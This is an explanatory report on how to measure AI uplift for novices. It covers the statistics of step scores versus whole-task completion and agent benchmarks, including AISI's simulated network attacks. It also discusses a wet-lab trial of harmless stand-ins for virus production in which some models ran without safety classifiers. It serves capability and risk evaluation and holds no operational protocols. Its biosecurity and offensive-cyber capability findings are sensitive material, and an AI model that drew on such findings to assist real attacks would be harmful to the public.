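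A trial with three groups could measure both the uplift from the public version of a model and the uplift that its safeguards prevent. In an invented example, 10% of novices succeed with only the internet, 18% with the public version and 35% with a research version that lacks the safeguards. The public version gives 8 percentage points of uplift, and the safeguards prevent another 17. These figures apply only to people about as persistent as the participants, and only while the safeguards stay the same. A trial without the research version would measure the 8 points but not the effect of the safeguards.

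### Worst-case and typical-user estimates

Gundlach and colleagues recommend predicting normal performance with the scaffold people will actually have, and finding a system's maximum capability by trying several scaffolds and taking the best. McFadyen and colleagues similarly distinguish between results at high budgets, which are informative about well-resourced actors, and results at low budgets, which show what people with fewer resources could do.

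For an uplift study with novices, the two kinds of estimate call for different choices.

| Choice | Typical-user estimate | Worst-case estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Public version with its safeguards | Research version with few or no refusals |
| Scaffold | A product people commonly use | The strongest of several, chosen on practice tasks |
| Budget | What an ordinary user would spend | Increased until results stop improving |
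| User | A novice with ordinary training and effort | A practised, persistent novice |

Evaluators should use practice tasks to choose the strongest scaffold, because picking the best result for each test task afterwards would count lucky runs as ability. Even a careful worst-case estimate can be too low. AISI says one of its own cybersecurity tests understated what models could do because of its token limit and simple scaffold. A basic test can also underestimate what a model can do in typical use. Astra's Standard score was much lower than its score with memory features that OpenAI uses in its ordinary products.

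A worst-case estimate for novices should still assume a novice user. If an expert operates the model, or the test confirms each correct answer, the result may show what the AI system can do with skilled supervision, but not that a beginner could supply it.

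## How do scores on single steps relate to success on the whole task?

A test that confirms each correct answer, or supplies the materials for the next step, measures how well people or models do single steps, but a novice working alone has to complete every step in sequence. Researchers still score steps because complete successes are often too rare to measure, while everyone in a trial can attempt at least one step. However, two groups with identical step scores can have very different completion rates, and a large gain in step scores may add only a few percentage points to the share of people who finish.

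### Multiplying the steps

If a task has n steps and a person has to pass all of them in order, the chance of finishing is

P(finish) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | steps 1 to n − 1)

The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is the pass rate on step 2 among people who have already passed step 1.

If 100 people each try all ten steps of a task and 90 pass each step, the share who complete the whole task depends on whether the same people fail each time. If the same ten people fail every step, 90% finish. If a different ten fail each step, nobody finishes. If the steps are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing another, the expected completion rate is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

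When an examiner tests the same people on every step, the completion rate has to lie within these limits:

1 − (sum of the failure rates) ≤ completion rate ≤ lowest pass rate on any step

If a task requires every step to succeed, its overall success rate can't be higher than the lowest step success rate. It also can't be lower than 100% minus the sum of the step failure rates, or zero if that result is negative. For ten steps with 90% success rates, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, so we can infer very little about it from the step scores alone.

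Real groups usually finish the whole task more often than they would if the steps were independent, because people differ in ability. Suppose half of a group never fails a step and the other half passes each step 80% of the time. The average pass rate is again 90%, but about 55% of the group finishes all ten steps. Of the people who pass the first nine steps, 98% also pass the tenth, since most of the weaker half has dropped out by then. If everyone attempted the tenth step, 90% would pass. Multiplying scores from separate tests of each step would therefore underestimate how many people in this group finish.

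### How step scores overstate and understate uplift

These three invented examples assume independent steps and one attempt at each.

| | Without AI | With AI | Average step score | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very hard step | 50%, 50%, 5% | 90%, 90%, 5% | 35% to 62% | 1.25% to 4.05% |
| Small gain on three steps | 40% each | 50% each | 40% to 50% | 6.4% to 12.5% |
| Small gain on ten steps | 80% each | 90% each | 80% to 90% | 11% to 35% |

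In the first example, AI raises the average step score by 27 percentage points but the completion rate by less than three points. Treating the 27 points as uplift on the whole task would overstate it almost tenfold. Even if AI made the first two steps trivial, the completion rate could not exceed 5%. A hard step like this could explain why participants with AI in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial tended to get further but didn't complete the core sequence more often, although the trial was too imprecise to rule out chance.

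In relative terms, however, the completion rate in the same example more than triples, while the average step score rises by a factor of only 1.8. Risk ratios multiply along the chain, so ratios of 1.8 for step 1, 1.8 for step 2 and 1 for step 3 give 3.24 for the whole task. Small improvements on every step also compound. A rise from 40% to 50% on each of three steps is a risk ratio of 1.25 per step and 1.95 for the whole task, so the completion rate nearly doubles. Over ten steps, a rise from 80% to 90% on each step more than triples the completion rate, and here the gain in percentage points is also larger for the whole task (24) than for each step (10).

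Step scores can also be too low because people can retry failed steps. A person with a 30% chance of passing a step on each attempt has an 83% chance of passing it at least once in five attempts. This assumes that the person notices each failure, has the materials to try again, and has the same chance each time. If instead three people in ten can do the step and the other seven can't, the pass rate is still 30% after five attempts.

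The completion rate also depends on how much work a failure destroys. If a task has three steps and each attempt at a step has a 30% chance of success, 58% of people finish when they get five attempts at every step. Only 13% finish if every failure sends them back to the beginning and they get five attempts at the whole task. A chatbot that suggested saving some of the material after each step could therefore greatly raise the completion rate without improving first-attempt scores on any step.

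Random assignment makes the AI and control groups alike at the start, but the people who pass step 1 may differ between groups, so comparing pass rates on later steps can mislead. Suppose a task has two steps, and each group has 50 skilled and 50 unskilled people. The skilled always pass step 1, and the unskilled pass it only with AI. AI makes no difference on step 2, which 80% of the skilled and 20% of the unskilled pass. In the control group, 50 people reach step 2 and 40 pass, or 80%. In the AI group, all 100 reach it and 50 pass, or 50%. AI appears to make people worse at step 2, even though it raised the completion rate from 40% to 50%. Researchers can avoid this mistake by reporting the share of all people assigned to each group who passed each step, counting those who never reached it as not having passed.

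### What happens between the steps

An examiner who wants everyone to attempt step 3 usually has to supply a good result from step 2. Suppose beginners bake an edible loaf 90% of the time with good dough and 30% of the time with poor dough. If half of the beginners who managed to make dough made poor dough, 60% of them would bake an edible loaf from their own dough, compared with 90% in a test that supplied a professional baker's dough.

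Telling people the steps of a task can help a lot. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, measured this using AI models, without human users. In a pilot with ten programming problems, 6.5% of attempts succeeded without help, 41.2% with a list of intermediate goals, and 88.8% with the list and working code for those goals. On 38 competition mathematics problems that a model had failed in a screening, it solved 17 when given the right list of goals, five when given a list from a different problem, and five when given generic advice to break the problem down. A novice with a real task has to find the right list, or get it from a chatbot and recognise that it is right.

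In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues gave six models 354 mathematics problems. They tested each intermediate goal separately and counted it as solved if a model got it right at least once in eight attempts. Every model had problems where it solved every goal tested but never the whole problem, even when given the list of goals and all their answers. These made up 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, or 24% to 37% after the researchers excluded apparent grading errors.

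Wang and colleagues selected problems on which a small model solved the parts but not the whole, so this doesn't mean that models fail to combine their results in a third of all mathematics problems. They also never tested the final step on its own, because its answer is essentially the answer to the problem. Some of these failures may therefore have come from a hard last step. Either way, combining the results is part of the task, and scores on the other parts don't measure it.

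Errors can also pass unnoticed from one step to the next. A beginner who has killed the yeast can still knead well, shape a good loaf and set the right oven temperature. If each of ten steps looks successful but has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that ruins the product, an examiner would give every step a perfect score, but only about 60% of the products would work. A person who checks the dough halfway through may find the fault and start again. A test that ends each step with the examiner's score doesn't measure hidden faults or the person's ability to find them.

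Leaving out a step can have a larger effect than any of these. If nine steps each have a pass rate of 90%, their product is 39%. An untested tenth step with a pass rate of 10% would lower the completion rate to 4%. The missing step is often a decision. *BixBench3* (2026), a test of AI agents on computational biology, specifies which analyses the agent must carry out and by what method. It therefore measures how well an agent carries out analyses, but not whether it can decide which analyses are worth doing.

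Specifying the method is reasonable because, as *BixBench3* explains, an agent free to choose could use a scientifically valid alternative and get a low score when its output didn't match the published one. But any test that follows one route also leaves out success by other routes. If a route has three independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing it is 12.5%. If somebody could also try another route with a 10% chance of success, and the outcomes of the two routes were independent, the chance of reaching the goal would be about 21%. An AI tool might help mostly by suggesting the second route, and a test of the three steps on the first wouldn't measure that help.

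### Estimating rare successes

Evaluators of AI agents often face a task that an agent almost never finishes. If the true success rate is 1%, 100 complete runs have a 37% chance of containing no successes. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate such small rates. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) then tested both.

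The milestone method uses the product rule to estimate an agent's success rate on a whole task. Evaluators divide the task into milestones, start the agent many times at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates. If a task with a 1% success rate consists of two milestones at 10% each, 100 attempts at each milestone will give about ten successes for each, which is enough for a rough estimate. Højmark and colleagues show that if the agent must pass the milestones in order, this estimate varies less between experiments than one based on counting complete successes, or at worst equally.

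Phuong and colleagues started the agent from a human-written solution to the previous milestones. Højmark and colleagues instead used the agent's own successful attempts, which avoids giving the agent a better starting point than it could have produced itself.

The other method measures how much expert help the agent needs, and Phuong and colleagues intended it for tasks on which the milestone method fails. Each time the agent has to act, it proposes several actions, and evaluators rank them by how probable the model considers them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. If that action is number i on the list, the method counts the expert's help as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information, and converts it into a probability:

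P(finish) ≈ product over all actions of 1 / (i(i + 1))

If the expert picks the first suggestion for two actions in a row and the third suggestion for the next, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or about 2%.

Højmark and colleagues point out the flaw in this formula. Even when the expert accepts the agent's first suggestion, the factor is only 1/2, so an agent that could complete a ten-action task perfectly would get an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024. Each easy action added to the end of a task would halve the estimate while barely changing the true success rate.

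They compared both methods with the results of 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks, mostly using GPT-4o. The tasks included running code and solving logic problems, and each subtask depended on the one before. When a run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every milestone correctly and in order, the milestone method worked well, with the true success rate falling outside its 97.5% interval on only one task. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it. The agents sometimes reached the right answer without passing every milestone. The expert-help method's estimates were too low throughout and had little relation to the true rates.

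In a safety test, underestimates are the dangerous error. Also, 100 complete runs can check an estimate only if the agent succeeds fairly often, so the comparison doesn't show how either method performs when the success rate is one in a million. Højmark and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from the statistics of rare events, such as those engineers use to estimate the chance that a structure will fail.

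*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) later used step scores on a task that suits them better. It applies AI agents to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks one at a time. Every agent receives the same strategy, so the researchers knew the correct input and output for each move and could estimate the error rate from a random sample of moves before paying for a full run. The error rate stayed stable as the number of disks grew. Even then, a projection over a million moves needs a very precise estimate, because the chance of a perfect run is 37% with one error per million moves and 90% with one per ten million. In a laboratory procedure, by contrast, the steps differ from one another, and nobody can look up the correct result of each one in advance.

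### Agents that get most of the way

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) was an early study comparing step scores with complete successes. The researchers gave eight models 40 problems from professional cybersecurity competitions, first whole and then divided into a series of questions. The last question in each series had the same answer as the whole problem. The table shows five of the models, each with one attempt.

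| Model | Whole problem, no guidance | Last question, after the others | All questions, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

The o1-preview model got the highest score on the guiding questions but solved only four whole problems, compared with seven for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions raised the success rate for four of the eight models, lowered it for three and made no difference for one. Most of these changes amount to one problem each, so chance could explain them.

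Some questions also gave away earlier answers. In one example from Zhang, Perry and colleagues, GPT-4o got the second of five questions wrong, but the wording of the third contained the answer. GPT-4o got the other four right, including the last, and so scored four out of five. It's unclear whether it could have got past the second step without the hint.

Those models are long out of date, but agents in 2026 still complete a far larger share of steps than of whole tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested AI agents on 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim using evidence from several programs. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The researchers scored the final result of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent they tested, earned 54.8% of the available credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks.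 Two months later, *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, gave similar results for its largest model, which earned 53.3% of the credit and completed 21.2% of the tasks.

Opus 4.8's scores also show that treating checkpoints as independent can greatly understate the completion rate. If each of 27 checkpoints had a separate 54.8% chance of success, the agent would complete fewer than one task in ten million, but it completes one in five. Success at one checkpoint evidently goes with success at others, because some tasks are easier for the agent and because a single misunderstanding can spoil several checkpoints. The average checkpoint score, by contrast, overstates the completion rate for these tasks.

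Models with similar partial scores can have different completion rates. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% versus 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% versus 18.2%). *OSWorld 2.0* describes agents that carry out individual actions well but forget instructions, miss new information and don't check their work. Less than 7% of the agents' activity involved recovering from mistakes and repairing them. None of the models compared completed any task that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

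In cybersecurity, some agents can now complete a long chain of steps. AISI built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. McFadyen and colleagues, using data from the same simulation, score progress by grouping the steps into nine milestones.

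The average of 22 steps describes Mythos Preview's results poorly, because three of its ten attempts completed all 32 steps and the other seven averaged about 18. Its average was about 38% higher than Opus 4.6's, but that figure doesn't show that no earlier model had completed the whole task.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a completion rate of 30% would require a pass rate of 96.3% on each step, and a completion rate of 60% would require 98.4%. An improvement of two percentage points per step, which a test of single steps could easily miss, would double the completion rate. (With only ten attempts per version, chance could also explain the difference between three and six. But the newer version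 also finished a second simulated network, which the earlier one had failed to complete.)

The same models did better on separate tasks. AISI has six self-contained cybersecurity tasks that it estimates would each take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. These tasks aren't the steps of the network attack, so this isn't a direct test of the product rule. But GPT-5.5 finished the network attack only three times in ten, far less often than someone who saw only these results might have expected.

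When an agent gets stuck early in a task, the test doesn't measure its ability on the later steps. AISI designed the second network to test attacks on industrial control systems, but the earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI notes that this doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. *OSWorld 2.0* deals with this problem by recording whether an agent handled a particular difficulty, failed because of it, or never really faced it, since a score of zero wouldn't distinguish the last two.

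Six in ten runs finished the whole simulated task, but that task is one long subtask of a real attack. AISI starts the agent with network access, and the simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that relevant tests now probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although such tests cost more and depend on the defenders' skill.

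### When can step scores be trusted?

Low scores on a necessary step are the most informative because they limit success on the whole task. If only 5% of novices with AI can pass a step, even with good materials and as many attempts as they would have in practice, then no more than 5% can finish the task, regardless of how well they do on the other steps or how much their failures overlap. This limit doesn't apply if novices can avoid the step, such as by buying the result or paying someone else to do it.

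High scores on single steps guarantee a high completion rate only when the failure rates add up to a small total. If 99% of people pass each of ten steps, at least 90% will finish the task, whether or not the same people fail at each step. At 90% per step, it is possible that nobody finishes, because a different 10% could fail each time. Most tests of novices produce scores well below 99%, so estimating completion rates from them usually requires extra assumptions.

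Multiplying the step scores gives a good estimate of success on the whole task if the test includes every necessary step, and each step's score comes from people who passed the earlier steps and are working with what they produced themselves. Participants also need the same number of attempts and the same feedback as they would have outside the test, and the researchers have to allow for other routes to the goal. The milestone method worked well under strict grading but poorly when only the answer counted, which shows how much the estimate depends on allowing for other routes.

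Researchers can check the other assumptions by letting some participants attempt the whole task. Suppose the step scores predict a completion rate of 20%, but only two of 50 people finish. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so the prediction is too high, and something between the steps must be causing failures. If too few people complete the whole task for this check to work, researchers can test longer segments, such as steps 1 to 3 in one go, and compare the results with what the separate scores predict.

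An uplift study needs this check in both groups, because AI may help people connect the steps more than it helps with any one step. In a hypothetical trial, the step scores predict that 10% of the control group and 20% of the AI group will finish, a risk ratio of 2. When people attempt the whole task, 4% of the control group and 16% of the AI group finish, because people without AI more often fail to connect the steps. The actual risk ratio is 4, twice the predicted ratio.

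## What happened when novices worked in a real laboratory?

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran the largest published laboratory trial. They gave 153 novices eight weeks to teach themselves five kinds of laboratory work, some with AI models and others with only the internet. The trial measured performance on single steps, whole tasks and a longer core sequence. Nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without. On most of the single tasks, more people succeeded with AI, but the gains were modest and chance could explain many of them.

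### Eight weeks without an instructor

Participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours). Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They received hourly pay and a completion bonus.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The AI group could use the internet and any current model from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week.

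The control group was allowed to use the internet but not AI. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the study's devices and network. Both groups could read online forums but not post on them, and they couldn't email or message anyone for help. In exit surveys, four control participants admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

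The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were pipetting (measuring small volumes of liquid), cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), virus production, and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, and passing all three was the primary outcome.

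Participants received safety training and were told the goal of each task, but they got no instructions, and nobody showed them how to use the equipment. They chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

Two couriers, who took no part in the scoring, collected the samples, which were identified by code names, and mixed those from both groups so the scorers didn't know who had used AI. After the trial, the researchers cut the passing mark for virus production to a fifth of its original value because the materials they had supplied made the original mark unrealistic. They did this before learning which participants were in which group, so the change is unlikely to have favoured either group.

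### The results

| Outcome | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
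| RNA quantification | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant.

Cell culture came closest to a statistically significant difference (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the control group passed (P = 0.025). Both P-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI, and tests that also allowed for harm would roughly double them. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests. Leaving out people who stopped attending can bias a comparison, although the two groups lost almost the same number (13 with AI and 12 without).

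The AI group was also faster at cell culture. Half of the AI group had passed by day 31, while the control group took until day 45 to reach the same point. People who passed typically needed three attempts with AI and four without. Together, these figures make a real benefit in cell culture fairly likely, although they aren't independent evidence because they describe the same people doing the same task.

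The researchers then divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them, the exception being the final step of cloning. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives 16 of 17 steps, evidently because it divides the tasks differently.)

The AI group led on 21 of 22 steps, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were separate tests. Anyone who finished a task also counted at each of its earlier steps, and the same people attempted all four tasks. A few unusually capable people in the AI group could therefore have put it ahead on almost every step. Several steps also counted as completed once someone started a task or requested materials, whether or not the materials were correct.

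The count also depends on which steps the researchers chose. Before the trial, they set an intermediate milestone for each task. Ten people in each group reached the milestone for virus production, and because the AI group was slightly larger, a slightly lower proportion of it did so. The list of 22 steps uses an easier threshold at that stage of the task.

Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. This kind of model starts from loose assumptions about the size of an effect and updates them with the data. Theirs treats the effects on different tasks as related, so it pulls each task's estimate towards the average. It also allows for some people being better than others at laboratory work in general.

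For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the primary outcome would have had if more people had finished.

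### Behind on the sequence, ahead on the steps

These results are compatible, because the interval for the core sequence runs from 0.24 to 2.62 and so includes a true ratio of 1.42. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants can substantially change a result like this. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have had six completions to the control group's five, and the observed ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

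The AI group's advantages also came at points that didn't lead to more completed tasks. In cloning, 22 people with AI and 18 in the control group reached the milestone, which required one product and tolerated a few errors. Passing the task required two products without any errors that mattered, and 12 people with AI passed, compared with 14 without it. The AI group may have lost its lead by chance, but the models also often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for this task.

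The results for virus production were similar. Of the 14 people with AI who passed this task, only four completed the core sequence, compared with five of the nine control participants who passed it. Only people who had succeeded in growing cells could attempt the task, so cloning probably stopped most of the others. AI may well have helped more people produce the virus, but mostly people who didn't pass cloning.

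### Why the per-task figure can't be multiplied

The researchers' model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is lower than its estimate of 1.42 for a single typical task. Compounding 1.42 across the sequence's three tasks would instead imply that AI nearly triples the completion rate.

One reason is that the 1.42 ratio was predicted for a hypothetical task, not measured on the three core tasks. The observed ratio for cloning was below 1.

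Another explanation is that the same people tended to pass several tasks. If people's results on the tasks had been independent, about one control participant and one or two people with AI would have completed the core sequence. In fact, five control participants and four people with AI did. Suppose that 10% of people pass each of three tasks without AI and 14.2% with it, and that in each group the same people pass all three. The ratio for the sequence is then 1.42, the same as for each task.

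People also had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Among those who passed, 14 of 53 (26%) with AI and 9 of 42 (21%) without it produced the virus, a ratio of about 1.23. So roughly half of the relative gain in virus production can be attributed to more people getting that far. Multiplying the ratio for cell culture (1.25) by the overall ratio for virus production (1.54) would count this benefit twice.

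Hong and colleagues say that their results rule out an average effect larger than about 2.6 times per task. This is informative because some people had expected a far larger effect, but the limit applies to single tasks under the trial's conditions. If AI gave independent help at each of many stages, its effect on the whole procedure could be larger.

### What people had expected

When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. In a companion study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 people before the result was known. The forecasters were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

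| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the beginners' actual success rates, the virologists greatly overestimated them, and the biosecurity experts fell in between. The virologists also expected the smallest relative benefit from AI. The groups of forecasters were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

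The planners' biggest mistake was about cloning. They had run pilot simulations and assumed that 58.5% of the control group and 85.5% of the AI group would pass it, more than three times the actual rate in the control group and more than five times the rate in the AI group. They were also too optimistic about virus production. For cell culture, they assumed 53% and 58%, so the control group did about as well as predicted and the AI group did better. (The paper says that the control group's success in cell culture was much higher than anticipated, which is hard to square with the 53%.)

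Because of these errors, the trial lost most of its statistical power. If the assumed success rates had been right, about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Given the control group's actual rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which corresponds to AI raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. For an odds ratio of 3, or a rise to about 17%, the chance was 73%.

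A trial would need about 400 people per group to detect the near doubling with 80% power at a 5% significance threshold, by the usual approximation. If the true ratio is 1.32, the Bayesian estimate, it would need about 2,500 per group. No laboratory is likely to train and supervise 5,000 beginners for eight weeks, so future trials will need an easier sequence, more time, or an outcome measure that counts partial progress.

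The primary result is therefore good evidence against the rise of more than 20 percentage points that the planners had assumed, but weak evidence against a smaller benefit. The study would probably have detected a rise that large, and the interval for the actual difference runs from about 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Sixty-five forecasters answered again after learning the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

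The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026, in which 25% of people with AI and 5% of those without it completed the core sequence. With that result, their median estimate of the probability of an outbreak, based on judgement, would be 0.7%. They evidently thought the trial was relevant to the risk, but not that five times as many successful novices would mean five times the risk.

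### How participants used the models

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but over the eight weeks some used almost no tokens and one used about 1.4 million.

About 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way for a beginner to ask what has gone wrong. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models and would have missed images sent to Claude.

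Heavier users of the AI did not do significantly better. The researchers could check this only for cell culture, since too few people passed the later tasks. An increase of one standard deviation in tokens per session was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so a fairly strong link remains possible. The number of images uploaded was not clearly linked to success either. Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because people who are stuck may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit.

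A participant's general ability seems to have mattered about as much as access to AI. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning was associated with 1.9 times the odds of passing cell culture, compared with about 1.8 times for AI access. However, only 127 people took the reasoning test, and they took it at the end. Prior biology experience had no visible relation to success, perhaps because almost everyone had so little.

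Both groups named YouTube as a helpful resource more often than any single AI model. People with AI divided their votes for AI among several models, so this doesn't mean they found videos more useful than chatbots overall. But they did keep watching videos even though they had a chatbot.

Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the control group became more confident that models would have helped them. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI group's disappointment to the limits of the models rather than the difficulty of the work. Neither group's opinion measures uplift. The control group was guessing about tools it couldn't use, and the programmers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI had made them faster.

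The chat logs give a more specific reason for the disappointing results. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they needed the model to analyse sequences and choose the right components. AI apparently helped participants submit their first requests for cloning materials sooner than the control group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

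Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why models with such high test scores helped so little. The tests may overstate how useful a model is to someone who can't recognise a wrong answer, and novices with more practice at using models might have got more help from them than those in the trial did. Both explanations may be true. Everyone in the trial had four hours of general training in using models, which is more than most people have had but little compared with the 156 hours they spent in the laboratory.

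### A trial of separate tasks

Even the nine people who completed the core sequence did so as three separate tasks, not as one continuous procedure. For virus production, the researchers gave them ready-made DNA instead of having them use what they had assembled in the cloning task, so an unnoticed cloning error could not spoil the later work. The researchers had also equipped and stocked the laboratory and divided the work into goals.

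These conditions affect the completion rate and the measured uplift in different ways.

| Feature of the trial | Effect on completion | Likely effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Working laboratory and materials supplied | Raises it | Lowers it if AI would have helped people obtain materials and set up equipment |
| Work divided into stated goals | Raises it | Lowers it, because the control group gets part of a plan for free |
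| Ready-made DNA for virus production | Raises it | Unclear, since AI might catch hidden errors or introduce them |
| Cell culture required before virus production | Lowers it for virus production | Raises the ratio for virus production, which then includes the gain in cell culture |
| No advice from other people | Lowers it | Raises it, because only the AI group could ask questions |
| Eight-week limit | Lowers it | Unclear |
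| General-purpose chatbots, little practice | Lowers it in the AI group | Lowers it, compared with specialised tools and practised users |
| Safety classifiers switched off | Raises it in the AI group, if anything | Raises it, compared with public models |

The trial banned outside advice to keep the two groups comparable. Ordinarily, a beginner without a chatbot could post a question on a forum or write to someone with more experience, so the ban took away the control group's closest substitute for AI. This restriction is realistic for an attacker who can't risk asking anyone, but not for a student or hobbyist.

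With another month, some people in the AI group who were ahead at intermediate steps might have finished, but the control group might also have caught up. Participants had especially little time for RNA quantification because the researchers didn't release it until session 23.

The task was also relatively easy. Active Site notes that the harmless virus is generally considered simpler to produce than a more dangerous one. The control group's 6.6% completion rate therefore probably overestimates how many similar beginners could finish a real project in the same time, starting from an empty room. The effect on the ratio between the groups is much less certain, because some conditions raise it and others lower it, and nobody has measured by how much.

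Most of the forecasters thought that success in the trial's tasks would correlate with success at a full procedure over several months. That is plausible, since the same skills would be useful in both, but it is an expert guess that the trial did not test.

### Other laboratory studies

In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight participants attempted fairly basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but the pilot is very weak evidence because it was so small and because everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude.

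The pilot's more useful finding was that beginners could manage basic laboratory work at all. The larger trial partly supports this, since more than half of its control group passed pipetting and cell culture without instruction. But success on basic procedures was a poor guide to success on harder ones, as fewer than one in five control participants passed cloning or virus production.

After its pilot, Anthropic co-sponsored a larger study with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio and through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum and Sentinel Bio are among the funders of the trial by Hong and colleagues, who say that funders were consulted on some aspects of the design but had no authority over it. AI companies have an interest in a finding of low uplift, so it helps that the researchers registered their primary outcome in advance and didn't know who had used AI when they scored the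 samples.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported more positive results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The report says that in internal studies novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. However, its chemistry and biology section doesn't give the number of participants or the success rate for people without AI. Because some novices in the larger trial succeeded at hard tasks without a model, the reported successes alone don't show uplift.

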